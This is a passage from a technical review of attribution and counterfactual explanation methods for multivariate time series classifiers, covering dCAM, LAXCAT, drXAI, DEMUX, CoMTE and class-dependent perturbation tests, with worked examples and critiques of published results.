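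When a single channel is enough to identify the class, treating channels separately gives much better maps. When the class depends on patterns coinciding across channels, a network that treats channels separately performs close to chance and only dCAM locates the patterns, though at 40 channels its network also drops to about chance. Because a map can't be better than the classifier behind it, *dCAM* suggests checking real data, where there is no ground truth, by counting how many of the random channel orders the network still classifies correctly. A low share usually means a poor map, but a high share does not guarantee a good one.

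Reordering the channels did not lower ResNet's accuracy. Over 23 UEA datasets, its mean accuracy was 0.793 with reordered channels, 0.766 with the ordinary input and 0.747 with separate channels. Running time is more of a drawback, because the computation for each channel order grows with the square of the number of channels.

*dCAM* also applies the method to recordings of surgeons stitching with a robot, which cover 76 sensor channels and three levels of experience. An earlier study had used CAM to show that novices stood out while pulling the suture with the left hand. dCAM attributed this difference to one channel, the angle of the left gripper, and almost none of it to linear and angular speeds. Knowing the channel is much more useful to a trainee than knowing only the time interval. The result is plausible but unconfirmed, because nobody knows which sensors the network used and the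 dataset has only 39 recordings.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (Serramazza, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), an independent comparison of dCAM with SHAP, was less favourable to dCAM. It used recordings of an overhead weightlifting exercise, done correctly or with one of three errors. The eight channels were the heights of the left and right shoulders, elbows, wrists and hips, extracted from video. To use SHAP, the researchers joined the channels end to end into one long series, cut it into 80 segments and rearranged the result into a map. In a perturbation test scaled from 0 for the worst method to 1.00 for the best, SHAP scored 1.00, dCAM 0.33 and a random map 0.07. dCAM also ranked the two hips as the most important channels, whereas domain experts consider them the least important. Results from classifiers trained on one channel at a time supported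 the experts' ranking, with accuracy of about 0.6 for an elbow and below 0.4 for a hip.

This counts against dCAM, but it doesn't settle whether its maps were faithful. SHAP explained a different classifier, ROCKET, which feeds the outputs of thousands of random filters to a linear model. The perturbation test measured the accuracy of three other classifiers, one of them also a ROCKET model, but not the accuracy of the ResNet that dCAM explained. That ResNet may have relied on the hips, and replacing the hip channels and recording its class scores would have tested this more directly. On a second dataset, of jumps, the random map scored 0.99 and SHAP 1.00, so the test was of little use for separating good maps from bad ones. SHAP did better on the weightlifting data, but it took 24 hours of computation, against 15 minutes for dCAM.

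### LAXCAT: learned weights for channels and intervals

Instead of recovering the channels afterwards, a network can compute a weight for each channel as part of its prediction. Hsieh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Multivariate Time Series Classification*, do this in LAXCAT, which uses attention twice. Each channel $i$ first has its own convolutional filters, which turn every time interval $t$ into a feature vector $c_{i,t}$. The intervals overlap by half. For each interval, a small network reads the features of all the channels and gives each channel a weight $\alpha_{i,t}$. A second small network then gives each interval a weight $\beta_t$:

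$$h_t = \sum_i \alpha_{i,t}\, c_{i,t}, \qquad z = \sum_t \beta_t\, h_t .$$

A final network predicts the class from $z$. The explanation gives each channel $i$ in each interval $t$ a score of $\alpha_{i,t}\beta_t$, the channel's share of attention within the interval times the interval's weight. For example, a channel with 0.9 of the attention in an interval with a weight of 0.8 scores 0.72. The scores over the whole recording add up to one.

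Like a transformer's attention weights, LAXCAT's are class-agnostic, because the network computes them before any class score. They can still differ between recordings of different classes. On brain-wave recordings of people clenching a fist, LAXCAT put more weight on the right side of the brain for left-hand movements and on the left side for right-hand ones, as the anatomy would suggest. This difference between recordings does not show which parts of a single recording supported "left" and which supported "right".

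LAXCAT was more accurate than two earlier attention networks on all four classification tasks that Hsieh and colleagues tried. On the fist recordings, for instance, it reached 87%, against 84% for the better of the two. Attention helped prediction, since accuracy on a six-class air pollution task fell from 51% to 40% when the researchers replaced both sets of weights with plain averages.

The evidence that the weights fall on the right channels and times is much weaker. For the fist recordings, Hsieh and colleagues counted attention as correct if it fell on the seven channels nearest the motor cortex after the movement began. That region received 24.2% of LAXCAT's attention and 22.1% and 19.9% of the other two networks'. But the region makes up 23.3% of the map (seven of the 15 channels over the second half of the recording), so even attention would have scored about as well as LAXCAT and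 better than the other two. In a synthetic test with three channels, where a square wave in the first channel marked one class, 10.9% of LAXCAT's attention fell on the wave. Even attention would score 11% if the wave covered a third of the series, but the wave's length was random, so the exact baseline is unknown.

### drXAI: testing attributions by selecting channels

If attributions identify the channels that matter, a classifier should do well on those channels alone. This gives an indirect test that needs no ground truth. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2026) uses attributions to select channels and so shrink large datasets. Its method, drXAI, trains a fast classifier called Hydra and explains its predictions for up to 50 training recordings per class, using either occlusion of whole channels or sampled Shapley values.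 It averages each channel's attributions over time, then combines the recordings into two scores. The first is the absolute value of the average, which lets positive and negative attributions cancel, and the second is the average of the absolute values, which prevents this. drXAI sorts the channels by each score, cuts each list where the curve of sorted scores bends, and keeps the channels that survive both cuts.

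The final ranking is no longer class-specific. A channel with an attribution of +2 in recordings of one class and −2 in recordings of another gets 0 on the first score and 2 on the second. drXAI may drop this channel because it keeps only channels that pass both cuts.

drXAI builds the replacement series by averaging the training recordings of each class into a prototype and then averaging the prototypes, so every class counts equally, however many recordings it has. If 90 recordings of one class have the value 0 at a given time step and 10 of another have the value 1, the ordinary average is 0.1 but the average of the prototypes is 0.5. With two classes, the replacement therefore lies halfway between the prototypes and is less likely than a series of zeros to favour one class.

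The choice of background made a large difference on synthetic data with 20 informative and 20 uninformative channels. The class depended on whether the frequencies of two short waves, placed in two of the informative channels, added up to more than a threshold. With the prototype background, occlusion selected 19 informative channels and no uninformative ones. With zeros, it selected only four informative channels. Shapley values selected nine with the prototype background and two with zeros. Three classifiers retrained on the 19 channels had a mean accuracy of 0.735, compared with 0.725 on all 40.

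The real data consisted of four datasets with 50 to 144 channels, each tried with the same three classifiers:

| Channels used | Mean accuracy | Share of channels discarded |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.665 | 0% |
| drXAI, Shapley values, prototypes | 0.692 | 82% |
| drXAI, occlusion, prototypes | 0.665 | 80% |
| drXAI, occlusion, zeros | 0.689 | 89% |
| ECP, distance between class averages | 0.697 | 65% |
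| Random selection | 0.606 | varies |

The attributions evidently carry information, since the version with Shapley values and prototypes beat random selection in 10 of the 12 combinations of dataset and classifier. But they can miss useful channels. On a dataset of brain recordings, that version kept five of 144 channels, and InceptionTime's accuracy fell from 0.677 to 0.598. With occlusion, prototypes no longer did better than zeros, as one might expect, since no replacement had won every earlier comparison.

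On real data, ECP did as well as drXAI, though with more channels, even though it uses no classifier and only compares the average series of the classes. High accuracy after selection therefore shows that the chosen channels contain information about the classes, not that Hydra used them. The test also doesn't check the timing within a channel, because drXAI averages over time. The synthetic result is better evidence, because there ECP selected 17 of the uninformative channels and drXAI selected none.

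### When channels influence one another with a delay

All these methods give one score for each channel, or for each channel and time point. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that such scores, as existing methods compute them, cannot faithfully describe a forecasting model in general. One value often influences a later one, in the same or another channel, so a score may credit the earlier value for an effect that reaches the model only through the later one.

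The paper's criterion compares two graphs. The model's graph has an arrow from an input to a forecast if the forecast still depends on that input once all the other inputs and forecasts are known. The explanation's graph has an arrow wherever the score exceeds a threshold. The explanation is "DAG-faithful" (after directed acyclic graph) if both graphs imply the same conditional independences. An input with no direct influence must therefore score zero, and two models that agree on all realistic data must get the same scores.

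A small example shows how a score can fail the first requirement. Let $x_1$ have mean zero, and let $x_2 = 0.5x_1$ plus independent zero-mean noise. One model outputs $x_2$ and another outputs $x_2 - x_1$. Given only $x_1$, the expected output is $0.5x_1$ for the first model and $-0.5x_1$ for the second. A score based on how far this expectation is from the mean output of zero is identical for the two models. No threshold on that score can separate them, although only the second model uses $x_1$ directly.

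For the second requirement, suppose $x_2$ always equals $0.5x_1$. Adding $x_2 - 0.5x_1$ to a model's output then changes nothing on real data but changes the gradient. In the paper's experiment, all four gradient methods tested, including integrated gradients, gave $x_1$ a nonzero score for this reason. FIT and WinIT, which fill gaps with realistic values, avoided that error but gave a zero score to an input that the model used.

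The argument proves less than the paper claims. According to its theorem, SHAP fails the first requirement whether it fills in missing values independently or according to what the remaining inputs make likely. With independent filling, however, changing $x_1$ never affects a model that outputs $x_2$, so the score for $x_1$ is exactly zero. The paper's own experiment with KernelSHAP, a common version of SHAP, also gave 0.00. The criterion also handles redundant inputs badly. If $x_2$ is exactly $0.5x_1$, each input determines the other, so by the definition neither has an arrow, even though the forecast plainly depends on them. A "faithful" explanation would likewise omit both of two duplicate sensors.

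The proposed remedy is a larger table with an entry for each source channel, time and target channel. A classifier's targets are its class scores, so its table would have one value for each channel, time point and class, which is an ordinary set of per-class attribution maps. For classification, then, the objection is to how methods compute the numbers, not to the use of single numbers.

It also concerns global explanations, whereas a map of one classification can validly divide up the difference between a recording and its baseline without being meant to recover a graph. But delays still affect how to read such a map. Suppose channel B repeats channel A two seconds later and the classifier uses only B. Shapley values computed with likely replacements give A some of the credit, because A helps predict B. Independent replacements give A none, but they test the classifier on combinations of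 A and B that never occur. Independent replacements suit an engineer checking which sensor the model depends on, while likely replacements may suit a doctor who wants to know where the event began.

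## What sets the predicted class apart from the other classes?

The most direct way to leave out evidence that two classes share is to explain the difference between their scores, $s_1 - s_2$. Class activation maps, gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values are all linear in the function they explain, so the map of the difference is the difference of the two maps. Computing it needs no new algorithm. In the earlier network with four time points, the shares were (0, 1.5, 1.5, 1) for class 1 and (0, 1.5, 1.5, 0) for class 2. Subtracting them gives (0, 0, 0, 1), which leaves only pattern Q, the burst.

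### Choosing what to subtract

Wang and Wang compare three ways to subtract the other classes' maps from the predicted class's map when there are more than two classes. Mean contrast subtracts the average of the other classes' maps, and max contrast subtracts only the map of the highest-scoring other class. Weighted contrast subtracts each of the other classes' maps in proportion to that class's share of their total probability, $\alpha_k = p_k/(1-p_1)$, where class 1 is the predicted class. For the recording with scores (4, 3, 0), the weights are 0.95 for class 2 and 0.05 for class 3.

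| What the map explains | Pattern P | Pattern Q |
|---|---|---|
| Score of class 1 alone | 3 | 1 |
| Mean contrast | 1.5 | 1 |
| Max contrast | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted contrast | 0.14 | 1 |

Mean contrast still ranks P first, because it gives the normal class, with a probability of only 1%, as much weight as class 2. Max contrast compares the predicted class with only one other class. It also makes the maps of the two leading classes exact opposites, as Eriksson and colleagues point out, so the second map adds no information.

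Weighted contrast is closely related to the gradient of the probability. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\nabla p_1 = p_1(1-p_1)\Big(\nabla s_1 - \sum_{k \neq 1} \alpha_k \nabla s_k\Big).$$

The factor in front is the same for every time point, so the two maps rank the time points in the same order. The gradient of the probability is therefore already contrastive, unlike the gradient of the score. Wang and Wang complain that researchers rarely say which of the two they are explaining. For integrated gradients, the two maps match less closely because the weights of the other classes change along the path from the baseline. The integrated-gradients map of $s_1 - s_2$ is still exactly the map of $s_1$ minus the map of $s_2$.

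Eriksson and colleagues repeated Wang and Wang's test of these maps on a network that identifies bird species. They used pictures in which the second most probable species had a probability above 10%. Its share of the top two species' combined probability averaged 0.288. They then kept only the pixels that counted as evidence against that species and blurred the rest, which should have lowered the share. The share rose to 0.402 with Grad-CAM, a version of CAM that uses gradients as weights, but fell to 0.199 with the weighted contrast of the same method. The single-class map had evidently marked features that helped the rival even more.

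A value near zero in a contrastive map is ambiguous, since the feature may support both classes equally or neither. Visser and colleagues resolve this by splitting each feature's importance into its effect on the target's score and its effect on the rival's. P then appears as 3 − 3 and an irrelevant feature as 0 − 0. In their tests on 202 pairs of image classes, removing their method's two top-ranked features changed the score difference more than removing two random ones. The method's advantage over a single-class ranking was clearest for features that favoured the rival.

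These two experiments used photographs. The algebra is the same for time series, but if both maps use an unsuitable baseline, subtracting one from the other can't correct that.

### Learning a mask

Other methods learn the map, adjusting it until the classifier responds to an altered series in a desired way. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, do this with Dynamask. It gives each channel $i$ at each time $t$ a mask value $m_{t,i}$ between 0 and 1 and blends the real value with a replacement:

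$$\tilde{x}_{t,i} = m_{t,i}\,x_{t,i} + (1-m_{t,i})\,\mu_{t,i}.$$

Here $\mu_{t,i}$ is a moving average of the same channel around time $t$, so a low mask value flattens a local peak but keeps the general level. Gradient descent adjusts the mask to keep the classifier's output close to the original. A second term controls how much of the series the mask may keep, by sorting the mask values and comparing them with a row of zeros followed by ones. If the user lets the mask keep one input in four, the target is (0, 0, 0, 1). A mask of (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0.2) is sorted into (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9), which has a squared distance of 0.06 from the target. A third term penalises jumps between neighbouring time points. The program can also search for the smallest mask that keeps the output within a chosen error.

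On synthetic data in which exactly one input in three mattered, Dynamask marked 32% of the inputs as important and integrated gradients marked 87%. Dynamask's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.85, compared with 0.79 for integrated gradients.

A moving average may resemble nothing in the training data. PERT, described by Parvatharaju, Doddaiah and colleagues in *Timeseries Explain*, instead takes its replacement values from other real series. It learns which series to use and how far it can mix each time point with the replacement before the prediction changes. A later method, from Enguehard's *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023), learns the replacement values themselves along with the mask. *Reproducibility Study of "Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions"* broadly confirmed the results.

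A mask that preserves the classifier's whole output does not separate the evidence for one class from the evidence for another. For the recording with P and Q, Dynamask would have to keep both patterns, because removing either would change the class probabilities.

### DEMUX: one mask per class

DEMUX, Doddaiah and colleagues' method for the heart attack problem, extends PERT to many classes. It learns the masks for all classes together, as a table $\theta$ with one row per class and one column per time point. Values range from −1 (evidence against the class) to 1 (evidence for it).

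To get its replacement values, DEMUX first sorts the background series into clusters. It then draws one series from the cluster whose centre is nearest to the recording and one from the cluster whose centre is farthest away. At each training step, it keeps the current far series or, with a small probability, draws a new one. It does this separately for each class. Because it chooses clusters by distance from the recording and not by class label, the classes' replacements differ only through the random draws.

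The altered series for class $i$ is

$$\tilde{x} = \theta_i \odot x + (1-\theta_i)\odot r_i + g ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies point by point and $g$ is a little random noise. The replacement $r_i$ takes its value from the far series where $\theta_i$ is zero or positive and from the near series where it is negative. Suppose the recording has the value 2 at some time, the far series 0 and the near series 1.6. A mask value of 0.9 keeps most of the original and gives 1.8, while a mask value of 0 gives 0. A mask value of −0.5 gives −1 + 2.4 = 1.4, which lies beyond the near series. Doddaiah and colleagues call the operation an interpolation, but that is true only for positive mask values.

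Training minimises the sum of five terms, where $z$ is the predicted class:

| Term | What it penalises | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation | A change in the whole set of probabilities under mask $\theta_z$ | The map reflects what the classifier did |
| Maximisation | A low probability of each other class $i$ under its own mask $\theta_i$ | Each rival's map shows what could support that rival |
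| Budget | The average size of the mask values | Unimportant points drop to zero |
| Smoothness | Squared differences between neighbouring values | The map marks stretches instead of scattered points |
| Shared saliency | Importance that class $z$ shares with others | The map of $z$ keeps only what is particular to it |

The preservation term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The other classes need a separate term because their probabilities are low, and a great many altered series would preserve a low probability.

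The shared-saliency term is the one that should make the map contrastive. Doddaiah and colleagues describe it as reducing the predicted class's importance at each time by the importance of the other classes there, weighted by their probabilities. The published formula is

$$\frac{\lambda}{C}\Big(\theta_z - \Big\|\sum_{i \neq z}\big(\theta_z - p_i\,\theta_i\big)\Big\|\Big)^2 ,$$

with $C$ classes and a weight $\lambda$. It is hard to reconcile with that description. If the double bars mean an absolute value at each time point, a point with $\theta_z = 0.9$ that no other class uses costs 0.81 in a three-class problem, leaving aside the constant $\lambda/C$. If a rival with a probability of 0.27 also gives that point 0.9, the cost drops to 0.43. The formula would then penalise unshared evidence more than shared evidence. It may contain a misprint, or the bars may mean something else.

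Even if the shared-saliency term works as described, it conflicts with preservation. Suppose the replacement series contain neither P nor Q. A mask that keeps only Q changes the probabilities of the three classes from (0.72, 0.27, 0.01) to (0.58, 0.21, 0.21), a divergence of 0.19. The divergence is 0.11 for a mask that keeps only P and zero for a mask that keeps both. Preservation therefore favours P, the pattern that the shared-saliency term should remove, and the outcome depends on the weights of the two terms. On one dataset, Doddaiah and colleagues got the best results with weights of 0.7 for preservation and 0.2 for shared saliency. They warn that a higher weight on shared saliency could remove important regions.

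Learned masks often vary between runs. DEMUX therefore stores, during its 5,000 training steps, every mask that leaves the predicted class unchanged, and returns the average of the last ten or more.

### Two measures and ten comparisons

Doddaiah and colleagues scored the maps on faithfulness and on overlap between classes. They measured faithfulness with AUC-Difference, which combines two perturbation tests. The deletion test replaces time points in order of importance and tracks the probability of the predicted class. The insertion test starts from the replacement series and puts the real values back in the same order. AUC-Difference is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, with the time axis scaled to a length of one.

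Suppose a series has four points. Deleting them one by one lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and inserting them one by one raises it from 0.1 to 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The areas under the two curves are 0.275 and 0.725, so the map scores 0.725 − 0.275 = 0.45. A perfect map would approach 1, and a random order scores 0 on average because its two curves mirror each other.

Intersection over union measures the overlap between two classes' maps as the number of time points that exceed a threshold in both, divided by the number that exceed it in at least one. If one class's map marks points 10 to 19 and another's marks points 15 to 24, they share 5 of 15 points, or 33%. The study averages the score over thresholds from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

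The researchers trained a three-layer FCN and a recurrent network with GRU cells on each of five UCR datasets, which had three to ten classes. They expand FCN as "fully connected", but the baseline they cite is the convolutional network that Wang, Yan and Oates introduced. They compared their method with nine others, including SHAP, Dynamask, PERT and LIME, which fits a linear model to the classifier's behaviour around the recording. The comparison also included TS-MULE, which adapts LIME to time series, and LEFTIST, which replaces random segments.

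| Classifier and dataset | AUC-Difference, DEMUX | AUC-Difference, best rival | Overlap, DEMUX | Overlap, lowest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, ECG5000 | 0.78 | 0.84 (LEFTIST) | 0.24% | 7.41% (Dynamask) |
| FCN, PLANE | 0.71 | 0.50 (LIME) | 4.31% | 3.23% (Dynamask) |
| FCN, TRACE | 0.52 | 0.52 (SHAP) | 2.44% | 4.54% (Dynamask) |
| FCN, ACSF1 | 0.45 | 0.19 (LIME) | 2.11% | 1.62% (Dynamask) |
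| FCN, MEAT | 0.58 | 0.36 (LEFTIST) | 2.46% | 0.27% (Dynamask) |
| Recurrent, ECG5000 | 0.81 | 0.80 (LEFTIST) | 0.01% | 1.0% (TS-MULE) |
| Recurrent, PLANE | 0.42 | 0.36 (LEFTIST) | 9.16% | 0.22% (Dynamask) |
| Recurrent, TRACE | 0.25 | 0.92 (SHAP) | 4.52% | 0.50% (Dynamask) |
| Recurrent, ACSF1 | 0.15 | 0.14 (LEFTIST) | 2.43% | 4.2% (TS-MULE) |
| Recurrent, MEAT | 0.75 | 0.72 (LEFTIST) | 1.81% | 0.30% (Dynamask) |

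DEMUX has the highest AUC-Difference in seven of the ten comparisons and ties in an eighth. With the FCN, it leads by a large margin on three datasets. With the recurrent network, it leads on four datasets by 0.06 or less, and on TRACE it trails SHAP by 0.67. LEFTIST also beats DEMUX on TRACE, with a higher AUC-Difference (0.91) and a lower overlap (2.16%). Averaged over the five datasets with the recurrent network, LEFTIST has an AUC-Difference of 0.59 and DEMUX 0.48, though LEFTIST's maps overlap much more on the other datasets except MEAT.

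DEMUX has the lowest overlap in only four of the ten comparisons. Dynamask usually has less, but its AUC-Difference is often poor, which Doddaiah and colleagues interpret as a trade-off between the two measures. A map can also overlap very little with another because it marks almost nothing or marks the wrong places.

They also report that DEMUX gives more consistent explanations. Across the ten comparisons, the standard deviation of its AUC-Difference over five runs averages about 0.006, well below PERT's 0.020 but close to LEFTIST's 0.008. This stability in scores is indirect evidence of consistent explanations, since two runs can produce different maps with the same score.

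A journal version, *Explaining deep multi-class time series classifiers* (Doddaiah, Parvatharaju and colleagues, 2024), extends the comparison to seven datasets and adds running times.

### What the measures reward

DEMUX's low overlap is partly a result of its training, which penalises overlap. The rival methods had no such penalty, and most of them explain each class independently. DEMUX's maps also serve different purposes, since the map for the predicted class is meant to preserve an outcome and the maps for the other classes are meant to bring one about. They might therefore differ even without the penalty. Doddaiah and colleagues tested DEMUX on ACSF1 without the shared-saliency term, which is meant to reduce overlap, and its AUC-Difference fell. They did not report how much the maps overlapped in that version, so the experiment does not show whether the term reduces overlap.

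The faithfulness measure also favours DEMUX. To delete a time point, the test inserts the value of the farthest cluster's centre, and DEMUX trains its masks on series from that same farthest cluster. SHAP and LIME estimated importance with other replacements. Papadeas and colleagues found that the best replacement for SHAP can change with the test, so some of DEMUX's lead may come from this match. A second test with replacements that no method had used would show how much. (Perturbation tests can also favour some classes over others, a flaw that *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) examines.)

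AUC-Difference tracks the predicted class's probability as the recording turns into a distant series. An explanation can score well by finding anything that keeps this probability high, including evidence against classes that were never close rivals, so AUC-Difference does not test contrast. A more specific test would replace the highlighted stretch and record the change in $s_1 - s_2$ for the leading rival.

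The choice of comparison class also weakens the study's main illustration. MEAT contains food spectra rather than recordings over time, and the recurrent network gave one spectrum a probability of 88% for chicken, 11% for pork and 1% for turkey. DEMUX marked three stretches for chicken that it did not mark for turkey. Pork was the second most likely class, but the figure omits it for lack of space. The stretches that distinguish chicken from turkey may not distinguish it from pork.

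Removing shared evidence can also make the decision harder to understand. Suppose the normal class in the example has a constant score of 2 instead of 0. A recording with P and Q then has scores (4, 3, 2), and the classifier assigns it to class 1. With Q alone, the scores are (1, 0, 2), and the classifier labels the recording normal. The decision for class 1 therefore depends on P, but a map that keeps only evidence unique to class 1 would show Q and omit P. Similarly, fur would become useful evidence for a cat if lizard were one of the classes.

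Score differences avoid this problem if the user makes a separate map for each rival class, because the map against the normal class still shows P. A single map merged over all rivals, whether by DEMUX or weighted contrast, doesn't distinguish between them.

### Counterfactual series

Contrastive maps show where the evidence lies, but not which values there would have led to a different prediction. Removing evidence is often not enough to change a prediction. When Crabbé and van der Schaar replaced the observations that Dynamask ranked highest in hospital records with the patient's own averages, the predicted outcome rarely changed.

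A counterfactual series is an altered recording, as close as possible to the original, that the classifier assigns to a different class. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (Schlegel and Seidl, 2026) describes the usual formulation, which minimises a weighted sum of the error in reaching the desired class and the distance from the original. If the user names the desired class, the explanation is contrastive. For the recording with scores (4, 3, 2), removing P is enough to reach "normal". To reach class 2, the counterfactual has to remove Q and change a little more, because removing Q alone only makes the two scores equal.

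Searching freely for the smallest change that changes the prediction can produce a series that no sensor would record. In *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification*, Delaney, Greene and Keane (2020) avoid much of this problem by using real data. Their method, Native Guide, finds the most similar training series from another class, uses a class activation map to locate that series' most influential stretch, and copies it into the recording, lengthening the copied stretch until the prediction changes.

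For multivariate series, Ates, Aksar and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data*, swap whole channels. They developed their method, CoMTE, for supercomputers, where a diagnosis such as "memory leak" may rest on 199 measurements of one machine. The user names a class $c$, and CoMTE looks for a training recording of that class and a small set of its channels that minimise

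$$\big(1 - p_c(x')\big)^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of channels swapped}),$$

where $x'$ is the recording after the swap. Finding the best set is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it quickly in all cases, so CoMTE uses a greedy search. It tries each channel in turn, keeps the swap that raises $p_c$ most, and repeats until $p_c$ reaches 0.95. If swapping channel A raises it from 0.10 to 0.60 and swapping B or C raises it less, A stays swapped. If adding B then gives 0.96, the search stops and the explanation is A and B. All the swapped channels come from one training recording, which guarantees a solution, because swapping every channel simply reproduces that recording.

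The greedy search has the same weakness as occlusion of single points. If either of two channels is enough to keep the original prediction, swapping only one has no effect, and the search may add irrelevant channels before it finds the pair. CoMTE's explanations are also coarse in time. *TriShGAN* (2025) argues that methods replacing a whole channel, or a fixed stretch of every channel, often change regions that played no part in the prediction. *M-CELS* (2024) instead learns a mask over channels and time points that controls where the recording changes, combining the mask and counterfactual methods.

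Unlike an attribution map, a counterfactual can be checked directly by running the classifier on it. But a successful check shows only that this particular change is enough to change the predicted class. A different stretch from another donor series might also have worked. A copied stretch also both removes evidence for the original class and adds evidence for the new one, and only splitting the score difference into its two parts shows how much each contributed.

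Counterfactuals can also be unrealistic. A classifier may change its answer because a copied stretch joins the rest of the recording at an unnatural jump. *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) adds a term that keeps the altered series close to real members of the desired class, using a distance that tolerates small shifts in time. Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues (2025), in *GenFacts*, instead train a generative network to produce the series. On radar recordings of gestures and on handwritten letters, their counterfactuals scored 18.7% higher on plausibility than those of earlier methods and did best in a study of how well people could interpret them. They conclude that changing as few values as possible is not enough to make a counterfactual useful. But people's preference is evidence of plausibility, and it may take an implausible counterfactual to reveal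 that a classifier relies on a recording artefact.

Most of these methods run a new search for every recording. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a model to choose which changes to make. Once trained, the model produces a counterfactual for a new recording without a search. The paper compares it with search-based methods on 13 UCR datasets.

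## How can one tell whether an explanation is right for every class?

Researchers can check a counterfactual directly by running the classifier on it. Attribution maps have no equally direct check, so researchers rely on perturbation tests and ground-truth tests. They usually report one average for a whole dataset, which can be fairly good even if the test detected nothing in one of the classes.

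The choice of measure matters too. Sarpong and Commey list several measures of faithfulness that are not equivalent. One is how far the prediction drops without the top-ranked inputs, and another is how far it drops with only those inputs. A third is completeness, a test that integrated gradients and Shapley values pass automatically.

### Two orders of replacement

A perturbation test that replaces only the highest-ranked points can mislead, as Šimić, Veas and Sabol showed in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* (2025). An extreme replacement value can push a recording so far from the training data that replacing any points drops the probability from 1 to 0 after one or two steps, which makes every map look excellent.

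The degradation score guards against this by running the test twice, once starting with the most important points and once starting with the least important. If $q_i^{\text{top}}$ and $q_i^{\text{bottom}}$ are the probabilities of the class after $i$ steps of each run, the score over $m$ steps is

$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(q_i^{\text{bottom}} - q_i^{\text{top}}\big).$$

It ranges from −1 to 1. A score near 0 means that the order made no difference, and a negative score means that the map has important and unimportant points the wrong way round. (AUC-Difference also compares two curves, but one of them comes from inserting points.)

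In the earlier network with four time points, pattern P fills points 2 and 3 and pattern Q fills point 4. If the normal class has a constant score of 2, a recording with both patterns has scores (4, 3, 2), and class 1 has a probability of 0.67. The class activation map ranks points 2 and 3 first, then point 4, then point 1. If replacing a point with zero removes its share of the scores, and the test stops after half the series, replacing points from the top of the ranking lowers the probability to 0.51 and then 0.24. Replacing them from the bottom leaves it at 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.42. The gaps between the two are 0.16 and 0.18, and the degradation score is their average, 0.17.

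A normal recording has neither pattern. Its scores are (0, 0, 2), and the normal class has a probability of 0.79. Replacing any point with zero changes nothing, so both curves stay flat. Every map therefore gets a degradation score of 0, and the test cannot distinguish a good map from a bad one in this class.

### A penalty for unequal classes

*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, a study from February 2025, proposes a correction for such gaps. It subtracts a penalty from the mean degradation score:

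$$\mathrm{DS}_c(\alpha) = \overline{\mathrm{DS}} - \alpha\,\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{C(C-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big|\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_i - \overline{\mathrm{DS}}_j\big| .$$

Here $\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_i$ is the mean score of class $i$, $C$ is the number of classes, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. $\Delta$ is half the average gap between two classes, which keeps it between 0 and 1. If one class scores 1 and the other 0, the mean is 0.5, which looks moderately good. The gap is 1, so $\Delta$ is 0.5, and with $\alpha = 1$ the adjusted score is 0.

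With two classes of equal size and $\alpha = 1$, the adjusted score equals the lower of the two class scores. With more classes, the penalty is milder. If six of seven equally large classes score 1 and the seventh scores 0, the mean is 0.86, $\Delta$ is 0.14 and the adjusted score is still 0.71, even though the test failed completely for one class. The study warns that averaging over pairs may understate the problem when there are many classes.

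### How far the scores differed

The February study applied both scores to four large UCR datasets. FordA and FordB contain engine recordings with and without a certain fault, Wafer comes from semiconductor production, and ElectricDevices has seven classes of household appliance. The researchers trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime network on each dataset, then explained 300 test recordings per class with plain gradients, integrated gradients, two variants that average gradients over altered inputs (SmoothGrad and Gradient SHAP), and occlusion. The test replaced points in steps of 2%, up to half the series. It used six kinds of replacement, including zeros, Gaussian noise and a local average, as well as constants from −2 to 2.

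Each class has the same number of recordings, so when there are only two classes, the two class scores can be calculated from the mean and the adjusted score. The table gives these class scores for occlusion maps of the InceptionTime network.

| Dataset and replacement | Mean score | Adjusted score | Implied class scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA, zeros | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.41 and 0.00 |
| FordB, zeros | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.19 and 0.02 |
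| FordB, Gaussian noise | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.34 and 0.03 |
| Wafer, zeros | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.54 and 0.02 |
| Wafer, Gaussian noise | −0.20 | −0.42 | 0.01 and −0.42 |
| ElectricDevices, zeros | 0.27 | 0.16 | (seven classes) |

On the three datasets with two classes, nearly all of the score comes from one class. The replacements with the best averages often had the largest gaps between classes. On Wafer, the same occlusion maps seem to be the best of the five methods when the replacement is zeros, but worse than random when it is noise.

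The results on FordB suggest that these gaps come from the test rather than from worse maps for one class. With a local average as the replacement, occlusion scored about 0.19 for class 1 and the plain gradient about −0.16, so the test clearly separated the two methods. For class 0, both scored between 0.01 and 0.02. If poor maps caused the low scores for class 0, it would be odd for a good method and a bad one to score almost the same. A test that barely reacts to class 0 explains the pattern better.

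Class sizes also affect the average. For occlusion maps of ResNet on Wafer, with a local average as the replacement, the implied class scores are 0.62 and 0.04. In the full test set, 89% of the recordings belong to one class. The average over that set would be about 0.56 if the larger class had the higher score and about 0.10 if it had the lower one, with no change in the quality of any map.

### When the replacement looks like a class

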